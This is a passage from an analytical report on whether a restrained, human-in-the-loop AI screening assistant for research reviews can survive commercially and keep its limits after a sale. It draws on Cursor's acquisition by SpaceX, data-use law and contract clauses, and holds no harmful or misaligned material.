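Suppose customers then ask for three new features.

**Import from email.** Many databases email researchers when new papers match a saved search, and customers want these papers to appear in the review. The researcher would still judge every paper, but the obvious design requires access to the whole mailbox. That would be the assistant's broadest permission and very useful to a later agent. The maker could offer the same feature without mailbox access by giving each review its own email address and having researchers forward the alerts to it.

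Customers want the assistant to automatically exclude papers that are obviously irrelevant. This feature moves a decision from the user to the software, but the only new access it needs is permission to write to the verdict field, so a funder who checks only the list of connected accounts would miss the change. If the assistant excluded 3,000 of 4,000 papers and was wrong about 1% of those, 30 relevant papers would be lost without anyone having read their abstracts. A narrower version moves the likely exclusions to the end of the list and leaves the verdicts to the researcher.

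**Scheduled searches.** Customers want the assistant to repeat their database search every week. This requires standing access, but the researcher still makes the decisions as long as they write the search terms and judge the results before the assistant acts on them. The maker can use a key that only runs saved searches and expires when the review ends. It could also avoid standing access by running the search when someone next opens the review, since Li and colleagues found that most apps with scheduled access can wait until then. If the assistant started rewriting the search terms to find better papers, it would be deciding what the review covers.

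The maker should also assess the requests together. Combined, scheduled searches and automatic exclusion would let the product find and reject papers while nobody is using it, even though each release added only one permission.

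## Whether restrained products are commercially viable

Every feature the screening assistant's maker refuses to build gives customers a reason to try a competitor. Restraint also raises the maker's costs and takes up customers' time. A funder needs to know how large these losses are, who bears them and whether enough buyers will accept them.

### What the restraints cost

A maker that doesn't train on users' data will improve its product more slowly unless it buys substitute data. Dong and colleagues trained CodeBuddy's completion model mainly on 50,000 samples. If the screening assistant's maker paid researchers $40 an hour for 50,000 verdicts on papers, at three minutes each, the work would take 2,500 hours and cost $100,000. This estimate is rough, and hired researchers' verdicts don't show how customers react to the live product. The maker would also have to buy new verdicts as research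 subjects and study designs changed. A competitor that trains on its users' corrections gets up-to-date verdicts and customer reactions through selling its product.

Checkpoints cost the customer more than they cost the maker. Careful checking takes an extra 16 minutes 40 seconds a day, or about 6.1 hours over 22 working days. At $40 an hour, that comes to $244 a month, while the assistant costs $30. A rival that could remove the checks without making the results worse would save the customer about eight times the subscription price, which the maker couldn't match even by giving the assistant away.

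Whether the checks are worth $244 depends on how many errors they prevent. Suppose, as before, that a careful researcher catches 80% of wrong suggestions and a careless one 14%. If *e* is the share of suggestions that are wrong, careful checking of a month's 880 papers catches 880 × *e* × 0.66 more errors than careless checking does.

| Wrong suggestions | Extra errors caught each month | Cost of catching each one |
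|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58 | $4 |
| 1.75% | 10 | $24 |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | $421 |

Careful checking is a bargain at $4 per error caught. At $421, it makes sense only if a missed paper could do real damage, and the true cost would probably be higher because people tend to become less alert when errors are rare. So as the maker improves the suggestions, its best sales argument weakens, because customers have less reason to keep checking them for the sake of quality alone.

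The main commercial drawback of narrow permissions is that the maker loses customers. A team that has to email 60 authors for missing data may choose software that can send the messages. Narrower requests for data may win back some customers, as the test by Li and colleagues suggested. The maker also has to pay engineers to build workarounds, such as the forwarding address that replaces access to a mailbox.

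### How far buyers have moved towards agents

Cursor sells a restrained product, its completion feature Tab, and an agent in one subscription, so its figures allow an unusually direct comparison. Truell (2026) reports in *The third era of AI software development* that Cursor had about 2.5 times as many Tab users as agent users in March 2025, but twice as many agent users as Tab users by February 2026.

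People may have kept using Tab despite the reversal. Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, also writes that agent usage grew more than 15-fold in a year. If the number of agent users grew that much, the number of Tab users must have roughly tripled to produce the new ratio. Most Cursor users now never press the Tab key, which would fit with many newcomers going straight to the agent. A maker of assistive tools may therefore first see a shortage of new customers, while its existing ones stay.

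Cursor has an interest in presenting the shift to agents as inevitable, and its own design choices contribute to that shift. In April, InfoQ (2026) described a new version of Cursor whose main screen is for managing several agents at once. Users can still switch back to the code editor, but it is not the default.

Revenue and usage figures support the same conclusion. Anthropic put Claude Code's run-rate revenue (current sales scaled to a full year) at over $2.5 billion in February 2026, more than double its level at the start of the year. The investor Tunguz put Cursor's at $2 billion in April, though that includes revenue from subscribers who mostly use Tab. OpenAI's Codex had more than 1.6 million weekly users by March, according to Fortune (2026).

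Agents also suit how model companies charge. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay per token, as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) explains, so the company earns more when an agent works longer. By September 2026, customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Revenue from a restrained product with a fixed monthly price can grow only if the product gains users or its price rises, which makes it a poor fit for investors who expect revenue to multiply.

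Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion and then to $16.8 billion over the first three quarters of 2026. This growth may slow, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is close to saturation. Even if it is, that demand is already far larger than a restrained competitor is likely to see.

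Outside software companies, adoption of agents has been more uneven. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people that ran in May and June. Among organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, the share scaling agents beyond experiments and pilots rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Among smaller organisations, it stayed at 22%. A maker whose customers are small research groups may have more time than Cursor's history suggests.

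The survey also found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with coding agents. This threatens any small software company, but a restrained product may be especially easy to copy if it has few features and runs on a rented model. A university's own programmers could probably reproduce the screening assistant's highlights quickly, but they would have more difficulty with an encrypted workspace or a well-designed set of planted errors.

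Agents can be expensive, and about a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs were limiting their use of AI. But customers who want to save money can switch to a cheaper model without giving up agents. One executive quoted in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Amplifying's *Claude Code* (2026) lists test results from June in which Claude Code cost $4.62 per task with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at its highest setting and $0.35 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the cheaper model scored much lower, at 50 against 77.

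### Whether agents deliver what buyers expect

In the McKinsey survey, 37% of respondents said AI had contributed at all to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, about the same share as in 2025. The figure covers every kind of AI, including chatbots, and doesn't separate agents from tools, so sellers of restrained products can't use it as evidence that agents don't work.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, do compare the two. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. They then measured the effect on lines of code, commits (saved sets of changes), pull requests (changes submitted for review) and releases of finished software.

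| Effect of adopting | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | – | +10% |
| Agents that work alongside the developer | +741% | – | +65% | +20% |
| Both of these and agents that work alone, combined | – | +180% | – | +30% |

Their explanation is that people remain a bottleneck in the later stages. They describe production with a formula in which the AI's output *A* and human effort *H* are poor substitutes for each other. With their estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, and equal weights chosen for simplicity, the output of one stage is

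*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If *A* and *H* both start at 1, *Y* is 1. Doubling *A* raises *Y* to about 1.21, and no amount of AI output can raise it above 1.26 unless people also do more. This is a milder version of the limit that Gwern drew from Amdahl's law.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app stores. The number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't. The researchers could judge software quality only indirectly, and they had no data on the software that companies write for their own use.

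None of this favours assistive tools. The gains from both autocomplete and agents shrink before release, but agents still have twice as much effect on releases as autocomplete. If human review limits output, a buyer's obvious response is to automate it, which a restrained product won't do.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software firm whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse didn't rise, but that measure misses many defects.

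The firm's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. That comes to about $37 for each additional pull request if AI caused the whole increase in output, or about $88 under the researchers' more cautious estimate that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Both figures are small compared with an engineer's wages for the same work, which helps explain why firms keep paying. But the researchers didn't measure what the added code was worth, and the firm was unusually favourable to AI, with no limit on spending. The study had no comparison group restricted to assistive tools, so it can't show whether those would have been better value.

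### Assistive products that have sold

Customers have paid for assistive tools on a large scale. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* (2026) puts annual recurring revenue at $400 million in November 2024 for GitHub Copilot, which became popular as a code-completion tool, and at $100 million in February 2025 and $200 million that April for Cursor. In March 2025, far more Cursor users used Tab, an assistive feature, than used its agent, so Tab probably accounted for much of Cursor's appeal.

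GitHub Copilot and Cursor were sold as completion tools when models couldn't do much more, and both went beyond completion once better models allowed it. GitHub now sells a Copilot agent, and Cursor (2026) describes its progress as going from completing lines of code to building "AI teammates". The products' early revenue shows that people will pay for help with work they do themselves, but not that they will keep paying once a capable agent is available at a similar price.

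General chatbots are better evidence on that point, because customers now choose them even though agents are available. In the McKinsey survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations were scaling chatbots across the enterprise, compared with about 20% for agents. Businesses also pay reasonable sums for chatbots. According to Amplifying's summary of Anthropic's share prospectus, Claude Enterprise users who didn't use Claude Code spent an average of just under $75 a month in the third quarter of 2026. Among those who did use it, the heaviest 5% spent about 20 times as much. The $75 average may include spending on other agent features, and it is for a general assistant from a famous company, so a specialist maker can't count on charging the same.

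These chatbots also lack the restraints that matter to a funder. A person may carry out each step, but the companies behind the most popular chatbots also build agents, and chatbot revenue helps pay for that work. Proton's Lumo comes closer to meeting that standard, though only as a side effect of its privacy policy.

Surveys suggest that many workers want to keep more control than a fully autonomous system gives them. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 US workers across 104 occupations about tasks from their own jobs. They favoured automation for about 46% of the tasks. On a five-point scale of human involvement, the middle level, an equal partnership between person and AI, was the most commonly desired in about 45% of the occupations.

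That leaves plenty of tasks for which a restrained product could appeal, but people who say they want to stay involved won't necessarily buy one. Telling a researcher so is effortless, whereas staying involved takes the screening assistant's users several hours a month. Cursor's users could choose either option, and a growing share chose the agent.

The people who want control also may not be the ones who choose the software. In the McKinsey survey, 47% of middle managers and individual staff reported some harm from using AI at work, such as stress, mental fatigue or pressure to take on more work, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers. A maker who designs for the staff still has to convince an executive who is less likely to have noticed these harms.

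### Relying on a supplier that sells agents

A company that builds a restrained product on a rented model may be paying a competitor. Fortune (2026) points out that Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all sell coding agents. Cursor's subscription has long offered models from two of them. Being a supplier's largest customer evidently doesn't stop the supplier from entering the same market. Before Claude Code came out, one Cursor employee estimated that Cursor accounted for 40–50% of Anthropic's revenue, according to a Business Insider report that Amplifying cites. By February 2026 Claude Code was bringing in about half a billion dollars a year more than Cursor.

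The supplier can also withdraw. On 28 August 2026, after SpaceX had bought Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's access to its models, proposing 12 November as the cut-off date. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says that the contract allowed cancellation for a limited time after a change of control (a sale or merger that puts a company under new owners). OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, 76 days, but refused to supply future models in the meantime.

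OpenAI said it withdrew from Cursor because it distrusted the new owner, since Elon Musk's companies had broken earlier agreements. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), from the analyst firm IDC, argues that the decision also turns access to models into a competitive weapon and strengthens Codex. Both could be true. Cursor's users can still connect to OpenAI's models with their own accounts, and Cursor has models of its own and a wealthy parent. A small maker with one supplier would have, at most, its users' own accounts to fall back on.

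The screening assistant is less vulnerable to losing its model supplier than a coding agent is, because suggesting a verdict on an abstract doesn't require the most capable model available. Its maker could keep a second model ready and test both every few months, using tests built from published reviews rather than customers' records. If the product then lost its main supplier, 76 days should be enough to switch. Running an open model on the maker's own servers would remove the risk of a sudden cut-off.

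The maker of a restrained product can realistically aim to be able to leave any one supplier, but its next supplier will probably also build agents. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing power to Anthropic, resell Claude and compete with Anthropic.

### How many users the assistant can lose

At $30 a month, 5,000 users bring in $1.8 million a year. Suppose each user costs the maker $5 a month in model use, hosting and payment fees, and that salaries and other fixed costs come to $1.2 million a year. Restraining the product adds $150,000, of which $100,000 is for the paid verdicts, bought again each year, and $50,000 is for engineering work on narrow permissions and encrypted storage. All of these costs are assumptions, and a real maker should substitute its own.

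If *F* is the yearly fixed cost, *p* the monthly price and *v* the monthly cost per user, the number of users needed to break even is

*N* = *F* / (12(*p* − *v*)).

Restraints raise the number of users the maker needs from 4,000 to 4,500, which reduces the number it can lose from 1,000 to 500. If it loses more than 500, it has to raise the price to *v* + *F*/(12*N*).

| Users lost | Users left | Price needed to break even | Increase over $30 |
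|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,500 | $30.00 | None |
| 20% | 4,000 | $33.13 | 10% |
| 30% | 3,500 | $37.14 | 24% |
| 50% | 2,500 | $50.00 | 67% |
| 67% | 1,667 | $72.49 | 142% |

The last row is a stress test based on Cursor, where agent users came to outnumber Tab users two to one. It assumes two-thirds of the assistant's users leave for an agent, which is harsher than what happened at Cursor, since people there can use both. The price would then be close to what Claude Enterprise users who don't use Claude Code spend on average. Some universities might pay that for a specialist product, but a researcher with a personal subscription probably wouldn't.

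A price rise can also drive away more users. If the maker lost 20% of its users, raised the price to $33.13 and then lost another 200 because of the increase, it would need to charge $34.61. The maker should therefore find out how customers respond to a higher price before relying on one.

Lower fixed costs help more than a higher price. A smaller organisation that spent $600,000 a year, including the cost of the restraints, would break even with 2,000 users at $30. It could lose 60% of its customers and survive without raising its price. A restrained product is therefore much more plausible as a small, stable business than as a company that hires ahead of its revenue in the hope of rapid growth.

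The increases in the upper half of the table are also small compared with the $244 worth of time each user spends on careful checking every month. Customers who consider the checks worthwhile are unlikely to leave over another $3 or $7, and a discount won't keep those who consider them a waste of time.

### When restraint could pay

**Liability** is a reason for restraint if an unsupervised error could lead to an expensive claim. Suppose the 5,000 users work in 250 teams of 20. The $150,000 that restraint costs the maker is then $600 per team. If the maker would have to pay for a $1 million mistake, restraint covers its cost once it lowers each team's yearly chance of such a mistake by 0.06 percentage points. If the customer would have to pay, the calculation must include the time spent checking, about $58,700 a year per team. The chance would then have to fall by 5.9 percentage points, which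 is plausible only where serious mistakes are fairly common.

So the maker and the customer can disagree about the same checkpoint. A maker might also want the checkpoint mainly as a legal defence, because the maker can then argue that the researcher made the decision. A tired researcher clicking "exclude" would be enough for that defence, so it gives the maker a reason to keep the checkpoint but not to find out whether anyone is paying attention. Insurers could correct this by charging less to insure products that measure how many planted errors people catch.

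Professional rules can remove an agent's main advantage, which is saving people's time. If a rule requires a qualified person to judge each case, customers have to spend that person's time whichever product they buy, so a tool designed for careful judgement competes on equal terms. In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software for health professionals from medical-device regulation if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A clinical tool that leaves the decision to the doctor may therefore reach the market faster and more cheaply than an agent that acts alone.

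A regulator may relax these rules once agents have a good track record. The rules can also conflict with limits on recording. A hospital may need a full history of who decided what, and a maker that keeps no history could lose the sale. Storing the history in the customer's own encrypted workspace satisfies both the rules and the limits, if the customer can produce it for an inspector without the maker's help.

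An institution can buy a product that its staff wouldn't choose for themselves. A university could buy the screening assistant for every review team because it wants its published reviews to be defensible, even if some researchers would prefer something faster. One such contract might replace hundreds of individual subscriptions and make the number of users much more predictable.

To reward restraint, though, a tender would have to specify that the software can't exclude a paper until a named researcher has entered a verdict and a reason, and that other programs can't enter them on the researcher's behalf. A requirement for "human oversight" wouldn't be enough, because a vendor could claim that a level 4 agent with an "approve all" button meets it. A promise not to train on customers' data wouldn't set a restrained product apart either, because GitHub and Anthropic already make that promise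 to their business customers while selling agents.

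## Making the restraints survive growth, sale and new owners

The screening assistant's maker could keep every restraint for years and then sell the company. The new owners would then control the database, the permissions and the release schedule, and they may have bought the company to build an agent. Cursor's sale to SpaceX in 2026 is a useful case because the buyer had access to developers' data well before it owned the company.

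### Cursor's sale to SpaceX

In April 2026, two months after absorbing Elon Musk's AI company xAI, SpaceX obtained an option to buy Cursor. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) reports that SpaceX could either buy the company for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for the companies' joint work. They began working together at once. SpaceX agreed to supply computing power, and both companies agreed to improve existing models, including SpaceX's Grok.

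SpaceX explained Cursor's appeal in its *S-1/A*, an amended filing for its share offering. It said that Cursor's product generates valuable data about developers' prompts, repeated revisions and software design decisions, and that it expected access to this data to improve Grok's training. Such records form trajectories when linked in order. The option also reduced SpaceX's risk. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) points out that SpaceX could use Cursor's engineers and know-how, then avoid paying the other $50 billion if its own technology hadn't improved.

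SpaceX signed a binding all-share agreement in June to buy Cursor for $60 billion. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO*, Cursor had no need to sell, since it was about to raise $2 billion from investors at a $50 billion valuation. But growth had already changed who owned it. In *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion*, Nusca (2026) reports that the four founders each held 4.5%. Together they held 18%, and each stake was worth about $2.7 billion at the sale price. A restraint that depends on the founders' resolve has to survive offers like that, and other shareholders may have the votes to accept one even if the founders refuse.

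Cursor announced on 14 August that the sale had closed. Two days earlier, SpaceX's AI unit, SpaceXAI, had released Grok 4.6, which Cursor's *Grok 4.6* describes as particularly focused on long-running agents. A footnote in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) discloses supplemental training on "anonymized Cursor workflow data" to improve coding and agentic performance. An unsigned blog post by onyxdigital, *Four months before the deal closed, the data was already moving*, argues that developers' data was reaching SpaceX while the acquisition was still an option or a pending merger. The filing and the model card both support this claim.

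It is unclear how much Cursor's records helped. On CursorBench, Cursor's set of realistic coding tasks, Grok 4.6 scored 69.9% and Grok 4.5 scored 66.7% at the same effort setting. This difference doesn't measure the effect of the records, because SpaceXAI had also trained Grok 4.5 with Cursor, and it gave Grok 4.6 a longer training run, more model-generated data and an improved training recipe.

In October, The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported that Cursor engineers had found a potential problem in the weeks before the August launch of Grok Bot, a personal agent Cursor was developing for SpaceX. The article describes an internal investigation and doesn't establish that confidential data reached SpaceX.

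The case also can't show whether a restraint would have survived the sale, because Cursor had made no promise to avoid agents and was already building them. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, told a conference in late 2025 that delegating whole tasks to AI would spread from coding to other office work. Cursor had therefore chosen to move from code completion to what it calls "AI teammates" before SpaceX made an offer.

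### How published promises change

According to its entry in Slack's app directory in February 2026, Cursor might store limited usage and code data for users who had turned Privacy Mode off, but "never for third-party training". SpaceXAI trained Grok on Cursor data before the sale closed, when it was still a third party. This doesn't prove that Cursor broke a promise. The entry described Cursor's Slack app, Cursor may have changed its terms in the meantime, and it may treat anonymised data differently. But customers would have struggled to work out which explanation applied. After the sale, it was also unclear whether a promise about third parties covered a parent company.

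*Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview*, by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, lists several small edits to Cursor's data policy that summer. In July, Cursor added SpaceXAI to the providers whose documentation users should check to see how long they keep data. ConductAtlas judged that the edit clarified existing practice without changing how data was handled. In a later entry, ConductAtlas (2026) records that Cursor's privacy policy dropped an explicit statement about not selling or sharing personal data. Such statements usually concern advertising, so the deletion is weak evidence about training. Still, a customer who wanted to know whether the rules had changed would have had to compare versions sentence by sentence.

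Some customers could protect themselves by leaving. Penn (2026), in *Warning*, urged people without enterprise contracts to find another product and request deletion before the deal closed. The advice was reasonable, but it came in June, when SpaceX had already been working with Cursor since April.

### What courts and regulators have done

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that breaks its published promises. Toysmart, an online toy shop, had promised never to share its customers' information. When the business failed in 2000, it offered its customer list for sale, and the FTC sued. Under the proposed settlement, Toysmart could sell the list only as part of the whole website, and only to a buyer in a related business that agreed to follow the old privacy policy. In the end, a Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed.

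In February 2024, FTC staff warned that a company might be acting unfairly or deceptively if it loosened its data policy, for example to allow AI training, and told customers only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. The warning does not rule out an openly announced change that applies to future data. A restrained maker could probably start collecting training data lawfully if it gave notice and an opt-out, as GitHub did for Copilot.

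The genetic-testing company 23andMe held the data of about 15 million customers when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. Its privacy policy allowed it to transfer the data in a sale. Many US states objected, but the court approved a $305 million sale to a nonprofit led by the company's co-founder. The nonprofit promised to honour the existing policy and let customers delete their data, but the data changed hands without each customer agreeing again. Many privacy policies allow such transfers, and customers covered by them should expect a sale to include their data.

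### Why privacy law seldom forbids an agent

Privacy laws regulate how companies handle information about people, but they seldom restrict what products a company may build with information it handles lawfully. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), truly anonymous data no longer counts as personal data. A buyer could therefore remove the researchers' names from the screening assistant's records and train an agent on the rest. California's privacy law also generally doesn't treat the transfer of personal data in a merger as a "sale".

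American bankruptcy law has a similar gap. It restricts the sale of personal information that people gave a company to get something for personal, family or household use. Researchers use the screening assistant for work, so the restriction may not apply to their verdicts.

One exception is the GDPR, which limits decisions made entirely by software when they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as refusing someone a loan. Excluding a paper from a review rarely has such effects. Another exception came in 2021, when the FTC required the photo company Everalbum, which had misled its users, to delete models it had trained on their photos. But the FTC was punishing Everalbum for how it had obtained and used the data, and a company with valid consent could have built the same models.

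### Ways to bind the company

Since privacy law won't do it, a maker that wants its restraints to last has to give someone else the power to enforce them.

| Device | Who can enforce it | What triggers it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Consumer-protection regulators; sometimes users | The company breaks a published promise or changes it deceptively | The company openly adopts a new policy |
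| Customer contract | The customer | A breach, or an event named in the contract | The contract expires, or the customer doesn't sue |
| Deletion before sale | The customers or outside body named in the contract | Signing a deal, or an earlier date | Someone has already copied the data or trained on it |
| Public-benefit status | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Directors neglect the stated benefit | Directors decide that agents serve the benefit, or shareholders drop it |
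| Share with veto rights | The holder of the share | A decision on an agreed list | The list omits the decision, or the holder consents |
| Nonprofit ownership | The nonprofit's board; public authorities that supervise charities | A sale, or use of assets against the nonprofit's purpose | The board approves agents to raise money or pursue its mission |
| Licence terms | Whoever owns the licensed code, model or data | Use outside the licence | The owner changes the terms, or a buyer builds a replacement |

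A customer contract can work if the other party is willing to use it, as OpenAI was when it gave notice to end Cursor's contract two weeks after the sale closed. But OpenAI had a powerful product to withhold and a rival coding agent to sell. A university has less leverage and less to gain from a dispute, and cancelling its contract wouldn't retrieve its data. When SpaceX's option became public, analysts warned companies that use Cursor to demand change-of-control clauses, according to daily.dev's *SpaceX secures option to acquire AI coding startup Cursor for $60B*. For the researchers' purposes, such a clause would have to cover the data as well as the right to leave.

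Deletion is a strong protection if it happens early and someone checks it. In July 2026 a security researcher found that Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding agent, was uploading whole code repositories when it needed only a few files. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI promised to delete everything users had uploaded. Playtech.ro's *Grok Build a încărcat codul complet al utilizatorilor în cloud* notes that no independent audit had confirmed the deletion and that turning off permission to train hadn't stopped the uploads. An outside auditor should therefore inspect the maker's storage and the data the software sends, as well as its settings page.

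Public-benefit status gives a product's restraints only limited protection. In Delaware, where many American companies register, directors of a public-benefit corporation must balance profit against a benefit named in its charter and the interests of people the company affects. But only shareholders, not customers, can sue over that balance, and they normally need at least 2% of the shares. The status also doesn't prevent a company from building agents. Anthropic, a public-benefit corporation, sells the coding agent Claude Code.

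A veto share lets an outside body block certain decisions without owning much of the company. The maker writes the list of decisions into its charter, so a new majority can't simply outvote the holder. The list has to be broad, because a veto over sales alone wouldn't have covered the first stage of the Cursor deal, when the companies agreed to share computing power and improve models together.

Nonprofit ownership removes shareholders who would profit from a sale. A nonprofit foundation has been Proton's main shareholder since 2024, which makes a hostile purchase very unlikely. But a nonprofit board can still choose to build agents. OpenAI's parent is a nonprofit foundation, and OpenAI sells some of the most widely used agents. To prevent this, a foundation that owns an assistive product would have to include the restraint specifically in its stated purpose.

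Licence terms usually bind a product's users but not its owner. A maker can bind itself too by giving the copyright in its software to an independent nonprofit, which then licenses it back for restrained use only. A buyer of the company would get the licence with its limits. The buyer could still write new software without those limits, and coding agents make that cheaper, but it couldn't start from the maker's code.

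### A clause for the screening assistant

The assistant's maker could combine a customer contract with a veto share. The clause below names a "guardian", a small independent nonprofit that holds the veto share and can sue in its own right. "Records" means researchers' verdicts, reasons and fault reports, along with the text attached to them. A lawyer would have to adapt the wording to the relevant law.

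> 1. Nobody, including the maker and any future owner, may use the records, or a model trained on them, to build software that accepts or excludes papers or makes tool calls without a person's decision.
> 2. If the maker signs a deal or option that could give someone else control of the company or the product, it must tell the guardian and every customer within five days. From the day it signs, it may not give the other party any records or any model trained on them.
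> 3. Within 60 days of signing, and before control passes, the maker must delete its copies of the records and every model trained on them, including backups. An auditor chosen by the guardian must check the deletion and publish the result. Customers keep their own copies.
> 4. Anyone who takes control of the company or buys the product must first agree to this clause in writing. A parent company and its other subsidiaries count as outsiders.
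> 5. The maker may not remove the decision checkpoint, widen the product's permissions or record more than the attached list allows unless the guardian agrees in writing. This applies whether or not anyone is buying the company.
> 6. The guardian or any customer may ask a court to stop a breach. A customer affected by a breach may also cancel its contract and get back the last year's fees.

The maker would also put paragraphs 4 and 5 into its charter, because a contract ends when the customer leaves. The attached list would contain the limited records and narrow permissions already described for the assistant.

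Suppose a large AI company buys the maker on the same timetable as Cursor's sale. Paragraph 2 takes effect when the maker signs the option in April. If it took effect only at closing, the buyer would have about 83 working days to use the data. At 200,000 verdicts a day, ordinary records from that period would cover 16.6 million verdicts. The restrained design would still produce about 16,600 fault reports, at one per thousand verdicts.

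The word "control" in paragraph 2 also matters because a maker can change owners without transferring its database or contracts. SpaceX, for example, merged a subsidiary into Cursor, and Cursor survived as a company that SpaceX owned. A Delaware court held in 2013 that a merger of this kind didn't count as assigning a contract, so a clause that banned only transfers might never have applied.

The buyer would still get the maker's staff, customers and revenue. It could train an agent on other data and sell it to the 250 review teams. Or it could discontinue the assistant, because the clause doesn't require anyone to keep selling a restrained product.

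American courts often refuse to enforce clauses that take effect because a company has gone bankrupt, so the draft doesn't use bankruptcy as a trigger. But the person running the bankrupt company may be able to abandon the contract, leaving customers with a claim for money. A team of 20 pays $7,200 a year, so if ordinary creditors received 10 cents on the dollar, the refund promised in paragraph 6 would be worth $720. The court might also let a buyer take the company's assets free of some earlier obligations, including the promise in paragraph 4.

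The clause is therefore least reliable when the maker has run out of money. The assistant's technical restraints are much better protection in that case. If the full history is in each team's encrypted workspace and the maker deletes fault reports after 30 days, a court would have little to sell. Giving the software's copyright to the guardian would help too, because American courts generally won't let a bankrupt company pass on a non-exclusive copyright licence without the owner's consent.

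Suppose the maker loses 20% of its users and its board changes strategy, deciding to offer automatic exclusion. A normal change-of-control clause would not apply, because nobody is buying the company. Paragraph 5 requires the guardian's consent, and paragraph 1 stops the maker from training the new feature on researchers' verdicts.

The maker could respond by starting a separate product, with new code and verdicts from paid researchers. The draft allows this, even though the new product would benefit from the experience of building the old one, much as Cursor's agent benefited from the training method developed for Tab. A stricter charter could forbid the company from building any agent at all, but investors would be less willing to fund such a company, and employees could still leave and build the agent elsewhere.

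The guardian could also be too strict or too lenient. If it refuses every change, the maker may be unable to add a log needed to investigate a break-in. If it depends on the maker for its budget, it may agree to too much. The maker could instead pay several years of the guardian's costs in advance, and the charter could require the guardian to publish its reasons whenever it lets the maker loosen a restraint.

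## Deciding whether to fund such a product

Funding the product could be a mistake even if the funder insists on every restraint described so far. Investors might have paid for it anyway, or the grant might do more to advance agents than to reduce people's reliance on them or the harm they do. To judge either risk, the funder has to estimate the grant's counterfactual effect, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it.

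### The case for speeding up selected tools

In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argue that people worried about AI should spend more on speeding up particular applications. They want tools that help people foresee problems (such as AI forecasting), reach agreements (such as automated negotiation) or deal with a specific danger (such as screening systems that stop people from making pandemic viruses).

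They accept that companies will eventually build most valuable applications, and doubt that a funder could bring an important one forward by decades. But markets have gaps and take time to fill them. They guess that extra money could speed up a fashionable or obviously profitable application by only weeks or months, and a neglected one by many months or years. A few months could matter a lot if they let a protective tool arrive before the danger it protects against.

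Their list doesn't match the distinction between tools and agents. It includes automated AI safety research, and even AI systems that enforce parts of a treaty, which would be agents by most definitions. The list therefore supports choosing applications by their purpose, and someone who wants to fund assistive tools in particular needs further reasons.

*Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research group Forethought, addresses the worry that such applications could backfire. Some, such as negotiation tools, are peripheral to AI progress. They could speed it up by adding to the hype and attracting investment, or slow it down by drawing talented people away from other AI work, and Forethought expects the net effect to be very small. Other applications could speed up AI more noticeably, for example if automating research in one field helps to automate it in another.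 For these, Forethought would weigh the benefit of having the application earlier against the benefit of having more time to prepare if nobody built it. Any speed-up is therefore a drawback, but not necessarily a decisive one.

This is a sensible way to frame the choice, but a peripheral product can also help agents in ways other than hype and hiring. A negotiation tool might record thousands of real negotiations and their outcomes, and the talented people who build it might later leave for an agent company.

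Some of the methods that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend add to this risk. They suggest collecting researchers' working notes and conversations as training data. They also suggest designing benchmarks, partly because a good benchmark allows rapid automated learning. Agent developers want such data and benchmarks too. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge in a footnote that optimising for a benchmark can improve a model at other tasks, and say that an ideal benchmark would have less of this effect.

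### When the market swamps a grant

Forethought describes three ways in which a grant can end up making little difference:

- Companies may already have taken the best opportunities.
- A grant may displace work that companies would otherwise have paid for, so progress returns to its old path when the money stops.
- Automation may make the same work so cheap later that paying for it now achieves little.

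A funder can also back work that new technology makes irrelevant, as deep learning did to earlier translation software.

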